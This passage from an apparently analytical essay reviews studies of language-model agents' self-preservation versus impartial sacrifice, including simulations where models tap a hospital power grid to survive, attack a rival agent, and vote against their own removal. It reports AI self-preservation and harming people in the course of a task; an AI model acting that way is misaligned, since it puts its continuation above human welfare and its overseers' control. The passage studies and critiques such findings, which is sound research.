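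It would be more revealing to see whether such agents make sacrifices for outsiders who could never have been in the lottery, because an impartial agent has a reason to and a selfish agent honouring a bargain doesn't. The Hugging Face agents seem unlikely to make such sacrifices, since they were attacking somebody else, whatever they gave up for one another.

### Survival against human welfare

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure how much models value different people's lives and the wellbeing of different individuals by fitting utility curves to the models' choices. By this method, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including the average middle-class American.

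This assumes that the model has settled preferences. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether models have states that are good or bad for them, describes a later study by Ren and colleagues that also fitted utility functions to choices. The correlation between models' reports of their wellbeing and their rankings of past conversations averaged only 0.47 across 42 models. The measures agreed more closely in more capable models, so GPT-4o's figures may be a poor guide to its successors.

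In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) observed how models acted instead of asking them to choose between described options. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a grid, but they are warned that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that tapping it harms people. Even in the scarcest version, all four can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery.

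Results varied widely across 570 runs with 11 models, most of them now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never tapped the grid, even when they were running out of power. Others tapped it up to 36 times in a run, sometimes when they already had enough to survive, which self-preservation can't explain. Nearly half the models behaved markedly worse when survival was at stake. Agents that left the grid alone survived only half the time, though all of them could have survived by cooperating.

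A model that lets itself run out of power rather than harm a hospital is doing what an impartial maximiser would probably do. But the prompt also called the grid forbidden and its use "a major ethical violation", so the model may only have been following instructions. To tell which, we would need a test in which using the grid was harmful but permitted, or forbidden but harmless.

### A stable aim or a role

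Rehm concludes that the models have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice. The 91% and 2.5% figures don't quite show this, because the two notes specify what the model should want, and companies train models to do what prompts ask. A model could act differently under each note and still have a stable disposition when given neither.

Changes that contain no instructions are better evidence. Rehm varied when a law removing any agent unable to catch enough fish would take effect. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when it would immediately remove an agent named on the ballot, and 55% of the time when the removal lay in the future and the ballot named nobody. In the second case, they approved their own removal as often as a peer's, although they could have worked out who was at risk from the catches listed on the ballot. When Rehm added a line naming the agent who would later be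 removed, approval was 51% if it named a peer and 14% if it named the voter. Nobody had told the models to favour themselves, and an impartial maximiser wouldn't have cared whether the line named itself or a peer.

Prompts can also invite a particular answer. Lu, Fang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, ask a model for the "superficial thoughts" it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. They count it as driven by self-preservation if its decision in *either* set serves to preserve it. A novelist given these instructions might well invent a secret schemer. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents in a simulation with too little energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. (The reported rates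 are all multiples of a sixth, so there may have been only six trials of each kind.)

An agent with a stable impartial aim would change its choices when the facts changed, but not when only the wording did. In one of Rehm's tests, a fake official correction raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's votes to remove an agent from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. The correction falsely claimed that fish were fatally scarce, that the removed agent had consented, and that it would be looked after. An impartial maximiser who believed all this would have changed its vote too, so the result shows that the model was gullible but is little evidence about its aim. A note telling the model to put itself first contains no information about the lake, so a maximiser would ignore it unless obeying such notes did more good in the long run.

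Reasoning at length moved the models' votes in roughly the right direction. In the five models that Rehm could compare directly, it lowered approval of removal by 2 points when fish were plentiful and raised it by 14 under fatal scarcity. It also raised approval more when the voter was the one to be removed. We would expect these results if the models were calculating how to save the most agents, but also if they were thinking harder about how a conscientious member of a fishing community ought to vote.

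An aim should also carry over from one setting to another. A model that leaves the fishery so that four others can stay should give up its places in the queue whenever a stranger would gain more than it loses, whatever the stranger's label, and keep them when the stranger would gain less. Even a model that did all this might only have learned to please a developer that likes impartial answers. Pleasing the developer and maximising welfare would require different answers if the developer wanted to keep the model in service but a rival company's model would do more good. An impartial maximiser would then recommend the rival's model.
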